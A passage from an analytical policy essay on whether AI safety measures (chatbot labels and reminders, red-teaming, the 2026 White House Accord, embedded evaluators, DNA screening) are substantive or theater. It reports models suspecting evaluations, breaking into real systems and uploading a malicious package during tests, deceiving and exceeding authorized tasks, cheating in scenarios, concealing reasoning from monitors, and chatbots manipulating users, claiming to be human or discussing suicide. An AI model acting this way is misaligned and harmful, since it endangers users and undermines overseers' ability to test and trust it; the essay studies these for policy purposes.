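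But someone determined to deceive can remove a label or use a model that never adds one. Ahmed also recounts an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. No labeling rule would have led the operatives to identify themselves. OpenAI stopped them by monitoring how people used its product, and the public doesn't see that monitoring.

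### Deaths and lawsuits over chatbots

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. The threat they pose is less in doubt than the remedy. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI.

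States have since sued OpenAI too. Florida filed a case in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

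These are allegations, and causation is hard to establish because people already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. But the deaths are real, and the suits quote long records of what the chatbots wrote. Many people are also at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million users at the time.

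New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | If a reasonable person could be misled, and for all known minors | For every user, at the start of an interaction, at most once a day |
| Recurring reminder | Every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for every user |
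| Crisis protocol | Required, and the operator must publish it | Required |
| Enforcement | Suits by injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines by the attorney general of up to $15,000 a day |

### Whether reminders help

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, criticized such reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be "a mistake" to expect much benefit for users who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Many of them confide in it because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip. Reminding isolated people that their one source of comfort isn't a person may make them feel more alone.

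Setzer's case supports the first part of this argument, because he would have learned nothing new from a reminder every three hours. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew the chatbot wasn't a real person, and that every chat appeared under a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence on this question. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that people who described a difficult situation felt more heard by an AI's reply than by a human's, but felt less heard when they believed the reply came from an AI. This loss of comfort could weaken an unhealthy attachment or deprive a lonely person of support. In a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers, all 981 participants knew they were using ChatGPT, yet those who used it most reported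 more loneliness and emotional dependence. Lonely people may use it more, but knowing it was a machine evidently did not prevent attachment.

According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders could be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully, and they urge researchers to find out which wording works and how reminders affect emotional dependence. Nobody has yet shown that the mandated reminders cause harm. Their argument is a reason to run trials, which the companies could do easily by showing different messages to different users and comparing the results.

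Some people do need to be told that a chatbot is not human. In 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell on the way and died of his injuries. Reuters reported that the chat had carried a small notice that AI generated the messages. A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would address his case more directly than a notice, which the chatbot's later messages can contradict. Researchers at the Uehiro Oxford Institute doubt that better warnings could fully overcome people's tendency to treat chatbots as persons.

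The three-hour interval is also an odd trigger. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night may never see the recurring reminder, though that habit may be worse than one long session.

### Crisis protocols

Both laws also require operators to have a way of responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. This duty addresses the harm more directly than the reminder does, because it applies at the moment of danger and gives the user something to do.

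Flags in a chatbot would also be correct more often than tip-line reports. Suppose software detects 90 percent of the 0.15 percent of users who are in danger and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. About one flag in eight is then correct, compared with one report in 1,100 in the example of the city hotline. Showing someone a helpline number unnecessarily does very little harm, so even a much lower share of correct flags would be acceptable. Calling the police to a user's home would need far better evidence.

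There is some evidence that publicizing a helpline saves lives. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021) studied the period after the rapper Logic released a song named after the number of the American suicide helpline. During the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the helpline received about 10,000 more calls than expected, and the country had 245 fewer suicides than expected, a 5.5 percent reduction. However, a hit song about recovery is much more engaging than a standard message in a chat window.

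Raine's case suggests how a protocol can fail. OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say it also discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. After his death, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company could therefore refer a user to a helpline, as the law requires, while its chatbot undermines that referral in the next message. The protocol is substantive only if the chatbot also stops taking part in conversations that increase the danger.

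From July 2027, Californian operators must report how many referrals they made in the previous year. That number alone will be a poor measure of safety, because it could rise if more users are in distress, if detection improves or if the software flags more harmless remarks. The number of calls to New York's hotline was a similarly poor measure of terrorism.

### Design, age limits and liability

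Other proposals try to change the product. In *Chatbots Are Not People*, Claypool (2023) warned of dangers that companies design into human-like AI. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) documented an example in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They examined 1,200 farewells by users of six popular companion apps and found that the chatbots answered more than a third of them with guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or similar tactics. In experiments, people engaged up to 14 times as much after these replies as after neutral ones. An inspector could test compliance with a ban on these tactics fairly easily by saying goodbye to a chatbot and reading its reply.

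Age limits go further. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and a federal bill, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from AI companions altogether. Such limits protect children even if no one knows which design feature is harmful. But they require age checks, which reduce adults' privacy, and they do nothing for vulnerable adults. Teenagers may also switch to general-purpose chatbots that the rule doesn't cover or may not cover. Raine's case suggests this, since he used ChatGPT for homework and then began confiding in it.

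Dickinson and Frazier would rather leave the matter to the courts. They argue that hasty laws about companions and other AI tools become permanent obstacles, and that requiring audits and disclosures without funding experts to evaluate them produces only the appearance of oversight. If legislators must act, they want laws that expire unless evidence justifies renewing them. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them reason to look for whatever remedy works, and trials can reveal internal documents.

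However, a court acts only after someone has been hurt, and it may never reach a finding. In 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims by Setzer's mother to go ahead, but early in 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle. The expiry clause has merit because it would give companies and researchers a reason to test the three-hour reminder, which would lapse after three years unless somebody showed that it helped.

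### Whether labels or reminders displaced anything

The deepfake laws cost governments little, and no program seems to have lost money because of them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn instead that people who blame AI for political lies may neglect polarization and the collapse of newspaper revenue. That is plausible, but both problems are decades old, and it is not clear that legislators were about to solve them. Restoring researchers' access to platform data would probably do more than another state-mandated label to help voters who encounter fakes on social media, but there is no sign that the label laws hindered this.

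The history of SB 243 is a stronger case. An earlier version would have stopped companion chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, and would have made operators report how often their chatbots brought up suicide first. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill but kept a reminder for minors. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or posing other dangers. He said the bill was so broad that it might amount to a total ban for minors.

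The milder law may have made the veto easier, but Newsom's objection would have applied without that law. Lobbying could also explain the lost provisions, because a reminder costs a company almost nothing, while a limit on engagement reduces its revenue. The crisis protocol passed in the same bill as the reminder, so the reminder did not displace it. The reminder does not seem to have reassured many people either, since states sued OpenAI within a year.

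## Red-teaming and the White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

Red-teaming can change an AI product itself, unlike labels and reminders, which change what people know about it. A red team tries to make a model fail or cause harm, as an attacker might, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses it finds. In 2023, American AI companies voluntarily promised the White House that they would red-team their models. In 2026, six companies voluntarily promised to let outsiders check their safety controls.

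*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming to Prussian war games of the early 19th century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge its planners' assumptions, and the Central Intelligence Agency created a unit called Red Cell. Like the airport checkpoints, red-teaming was part of the response to the attacks, but few members of the public saw it.

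### How an exercise works

A red-teaming exercise usually begins with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the AI model, what harm they might do and what resources they have. The developer chooses the testers and decides how much access to give them. Some testers can only send prompts, as a customer would, while others get a version without safeguards. The testers record the harmful responses, and the developer retrains the model or adds filters. Ideally, the testers then test the model again.

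Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that the results depend heavily on who does the testing. Experts had few limits on their time, and two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept probing for the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. They may therefore miss dangers that take skill and patience to find. Developers also use AI models as testers, which can produce many attacks, but the software that judges the replies was trained on existing collections of offensive text and may miss other kinds of harm.

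Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and content safety, to test it, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). That summer, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, tried to make leading models produce harmful content. The organizers had made the exercise easy enough for people with no programming knowledge, including children, to take part.

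### What a clean result shows

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. A test in which every attack fails proves much less. Suppose testers send a model *n* prompts, drawn at random from the kind its users will send, and get no harmful answers. If the true share of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share is below 0.03 percent. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, up to 300,000 of those answers could still be harmful. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, since they can keep trying until one works and then share it.

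The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The covert tests of American airports were informative because screeners did not know who the testers were. But AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended.

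If suspicion changes a model's behavior, only the remaining 4 percent of tests show what it does when it believes a situation is real. The 10,000 clean tests then count as 400, and the upper limit on harmful answers rises from 0.03 to 0.75 percent. This is the worst case, because a model may suspect a test and still behave normally. But Anthropic says that such suspicion makes real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

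More testing cannot remove the uncertainty. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare the problem to testing ordinary software, in which the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 300 yes-or-no branches can have 2³⁰⁰ paths, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers can try only a tiny sample, so any claim about the rest is a prediction based on assumptions about where the errors are. Testers of language models have the same problem because the models accept so many prompts. The models' safeguards can also be fragile, since researchers have broken them by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

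This rules out a guarantee of safety, but testing still has value. A developer that finds and fixes 50 weaknesses has probably made its model safer, even if it can't say how many are left.

### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, were the first to make a detailed case that AI red-teaming can be security theater. They compared six exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. All six found risky behavior, but none led to a decision not to release a model. Organizers published specific examples of their findings for only three of the exercises, and the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, for only one. Developers often said so little about their fixes that outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

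Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating red-teaming "as a panacea for every possible risk" comes close to security theater, because no one agrees on what it involves and officials may take the word as a sign that a model is safe. They did not say that testing was useless, and in all six cases it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Under Schneier's definition, a test that leads to a real fix isn't theater. Majumdar and colleagues consider red-teaming merely performative unless the organization tracks what its testers find, fixes it and checks the fix.

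Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and found that 69 dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech, while 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as leaking private data. They think the disputed harms have taken attention from the others, which would be a case of displacement. But they count bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm, so the disputed harms are not necessarily less serious.

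Their point about incentives is stronger. A company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release, because their employer wants to sell the product, and outside testers who would recommend it often have no power to enforce it. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, add that employees may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

Companies have commercial reasons to test well. Gillespie and colleagues point out that businesses want chatbots that behave consistently and don't invent facts, so the first developer to achieve this could capture the market. This incentive is strongest for failures that customers notice. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer has looked hard for rare and catastrophic failures, so developers gain less commercially from that work.

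Spelda and Stritecky treat safety claims as a way to manage public unease. They draw on the work of Didier Bigo, a security scholar who studied how officials use routine risk management to establish their authority to say what is dangerous or safe. On this account, an AI company admits that its technology carries risks, points to its testing and announces more research, and governments come to equate safety with the testing. Their main example is President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which mentioned red-teaming eight times. President Donald Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025.

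Spelda and Stritecky's argument resembles Murray Edelman's account of symbolic reassurance, and it has the same gap. They show that companies promised more than their tools could deliver, but not that the promises calmed anybody. They also recommend small models built for one task, such as a LinkedIn model that matches candidates with jobs, because testers can cover a narrow range of uses more thoroughly. That would help where a small model is good enough, but most concern about catastrophe is about general-purpose models, which developers are unlikely to give up.

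### Scoring the promises of 2023

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. They made eight promises:

- to test models internally and externally before release;
- to share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- to protect the weights of unreleased models;
- to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
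- to help people recognize AI-made content;
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- to study risks to society;
- to use AI to address major social problems.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored the 16 companies against it. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent. Eleven scored zero on that promise, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent, close to the overall average.

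The scores measure what companies had publicly disclosed. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, but researchers found no public evidence that it did. Companies have some reason to keep security details private, since they could help a thief. The scores can also be too high, because a company may publish a good policy and not follow it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments in a form that others can verify. This seems right for most of the eight commitments, but publication is a poor way to verify security. A government inspector or trusted auditor could examine the defenses in confidence and publish only a verdict.

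A high score for disclosure was not a reliable sign of safe practice either. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began in a test at OpenAI, the top-scoring company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is only one company, but a rubric based on public documents could hardly have detected warnings that executives ignored in private.

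### Tests that caused incidents

Tests at companies other than OpenAI also went wrong. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

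The models in these incidents behaved worse because they believed they were being tested, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. The incidents also support the argument by Majumdar and colleagues that AI red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. A team that had asked how the test environment might fail could have found the open internet connection.

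In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

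Solender (2026) called the mood in Congress "panic" in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, but the alarm followed break-ins that the companies had confirmed, and some of the people raising it had worked on the models. The break-ins don't show whether the fear of extinction was out of proportion. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models low-risk, so someone could be very worried about the future without thinking that the models of 2026 were about to cause a catastrophe.

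### The Accord of 29 September

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in official use. The order was almost purely symbolic, since a new name doesn't make a model safer.

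The Accord has more substance. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four "layers of controls and audits", which the first two columns below summarize. The third column lists decisions that these terms seem to leave to the company.

| Layer | What the company promises | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Which controls to use and how much risk to accept |
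| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | How large and how powerful the team is |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | To obtain an independent assessment of the controls | Whom to hire and what access to give |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Whether a bad report stops a release |

Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the promise about hacking follows the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This only partly fits the prediction that officials design measures around the last event, because the same layer also covers biological and chemical threats. The four layers do not mention protecting model weights, the area where companies had scored worst after 2023.

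Voters could see the signing, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had hired a capable auditor or a compliant one.

The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that breaks its promises might still face legal trouble, since American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, but a prosecutor would need a promise specific enough to prove false.

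Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Under the third layer, auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An honest auditor could therefore approve weak controls because the company had followed them, which is the form of decoupling that Bromley and Powell described.

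Supporters see the Accord as responsible self-government. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Amodei, who has argued for slowing development of the most advanced AI, signed it but called it only "a start", as Basu reports. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

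These statements openly present reassurance as an aim, which is harmless if the controls work. The better argument for the Accord is that it can start quickly and change easily. Developers understand their models better than legislators do, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve. A statute that named particular tests might be out of date within a year. But a law could require outside audits and let a regulator revise the details, so the promises do not have to be voluntary to be flexible.

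The government has since made the promises somewhat firmer. On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

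Unlike the promises in the original text, a promise to hire an auditor by a set date is one that anyone can check. Minimum standards could also answer Wheeler's objection, if they are demanding and the companies do not write them alone. But the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to judge a company against except its own rules.

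### Whether the Accord displaced a law

On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations on a safety bill were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him, said the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. According to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), the talks had been in trouble for weeks because of disagreements over how far the bill should go.

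The negotiators had discussed strong measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a mid-September draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly including SB 53. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own bill.

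Another bill failed on the day of the signing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. The Accord may have made no difference, although the timing looks suspicious, because such a request can fail even if most senators support the bill.

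The main talks had stalled before anyone signed, which counts against the simplest form of displacement. But senators may have known an agreement was coming, and the administration had long made its preference clear. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Republican senators had less reason to compromise on a bill their own president might not want.

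A similar pattern had appeared earlier in the year. In May the administration announced voluntary agreements that gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, access to new models before release. An executive order in June formalized the option of such reviews. According to the consultancy EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry raised concerns about its effect on innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, Fortune (2026) reports. Industry influence explains these events at least as well as a wish to calm the public.

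The Accord seems to have filled a gap that the administration had helped to keep open. It could still displace a law later if members of Congress cite it as a reason to stop negotiating, although the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Accord did not quiet everyone who wanted stronger action. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill, and California sued OpenAI in November.

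### A test that stopped a release

None of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had kept a model off the market, but in September 2026 OpenAI shelved one after internal safety tests. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

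This is strong evidence against the view that companies test only for show. OpenAI had a standard that a model could fail, and when one did, the company did not go ahead with a planned release. The decision became public a day before the Accord was signed, so the Accord's controls cannot have caused it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

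But OpenAI made the decision when it was under unusual pressure. Its models had recently broken into other organizations' systems, and another incident would have been very damaging. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision. The test may have mattered most because it gave people inside the company a definite result to cite. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have acted on the same result under less pressure, or if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

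OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan found that the new model cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, less often than any other model on the list. The delay may have given OpenAI time to fix the problem. However, Gray Swan's scenarios differ from the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and they cannot rule out that the newer model is better at recognizing tests.

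### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually seen only what a developer chose to show them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

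The arrangement is a little weaker than the comparison with banks suggests. Bank examiners work for the government, which can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. Anthropic also chose its examiner. Even so, evaluators who can look around a company are much more likely than readers of its published policies to notice ignored warnings or a badly configured test. Voters in Bueno de Mesquita's model lack this kind of check on hidden work.

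OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each will work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. An agreed scope protects trade secrets, but it may also keep an evaluator from examining a problem that nobody thought to include.

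Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to speak freely. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that they dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say may tell evaluators nothing.

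Better access to companies will not solve every measurement problem, and it may come just as models become harder to evaluate. Evaluators often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because it can reveal an intention that the answer conceals. The UK AI Security Institute found that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It says other methods cannot yet fully replace the evidence that visible reasoning provides.

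## Restricting AI models or screening orders for synthetic DNA

Audits, evaluators and red teams all examine an AI company or its model. For some dangers, a government can instead put checks on a later step that an attacker may have to take with or without AI. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer. Biosecurity is therefore a good test of the displacement claim. If concern about AI models has drawn money, attention or political will away from screening DNA orders, the critics' account of the years after 2001 applies here too.

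### Where each measure acts

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous biological requests, and some also monitor conversations and ban users. A government can go further and restrict which models a company may release, or to whom. The table shows, in general terms, where safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders could interrupt an attack.

| Step | Safeguards on AI models | Screening of DNA orders |
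|---|---|---|
| Learning and planning | Main effect: the model refuses, or the company notices | None |
| Obtaining materials | Some, if the plotter asks a model for help | Main effect: the supplier refuses or reports the order |
| Laboratory work | Some: the model declines to solve problems | Some, if a machine in the laboratory makes the DNA |
| Release | Little | None |
| Outbreak | None | None |

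Once people fall ill, the outcome depends on disease surveillance, hospitals and vaccines, which also help against natural outbreaks.

Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards stop 20 percent of plots and screening stops 50 percent of the rest. With both in place, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of plots continue, compared with 50 percent with screening alone and 80 percent with safeguards alone. Both are worth having, but adopting the safeguards would be a mistake if it prevented the screening, because a measure that works can still do harm by displacing a more effective one.

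### The argument for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had studied the election deepfakes of 2024, set out the case against restricting models in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen abilities justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

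- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but that has not yet occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of the three an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. Such interventions can take effect quickly. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

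Kapoor and Narayanan understand the appeal of such measures, which are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk, and tractable because the president can act alone. Resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and somebody to help hospitals and local governments prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan think the federal government has become bad at this after decades of adding procedures and veto points.

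They also doubt that restrictions would remain effective. Nuclear nonproliferation relies on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are well known. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding restrictions. They cite as precedent a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have criminalized posting any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

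For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene at later steps, by screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials more closely and having trusted experts test for gaps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of a broad portfolio of defenses. They expect AI to transform society and accept that slowing it can provide valuable time, but they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The essay announces a new research organization that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the subject.

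The argument needs the three marks to separate the two measures more clearly than they do. Compulsory DNA screening is also precautionary, since no known attack has used mail-order DNA. It burdens suppliers and customers who have done nothing wrong, and the White House issued the newest American rules under an executive order. The better reason to prefer screening is its small burden. A supplier can check an order and still fill it, whereas a ban on releasing a model denies the model to everyone.

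### Screening rules in the United States and Europe

The 2024 US screening framework came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders, but it let suppliers vouch for their own screening. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline by 15 months.

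The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it comes fully into force in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers, the machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

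The screening requirement looks substantive because complying with it changes which orders a supplier fills, and a supplier can fail to comply. NIST will red-team both suppliers and screening systems. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals without federal money. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by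 the journal *Science*.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending in November. NTI wants Congress to merge them into a law that covers every supplier selling to American customers, and hopes it will pass early in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Lobbying does not easily explain the delay, since major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. Responsible firms now compete with firms that skip screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds support from both parties and from industry, and names congressional gridlock as an obstacle.

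Britain's screening guidance, published in October 2024, is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve before it takes effect. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

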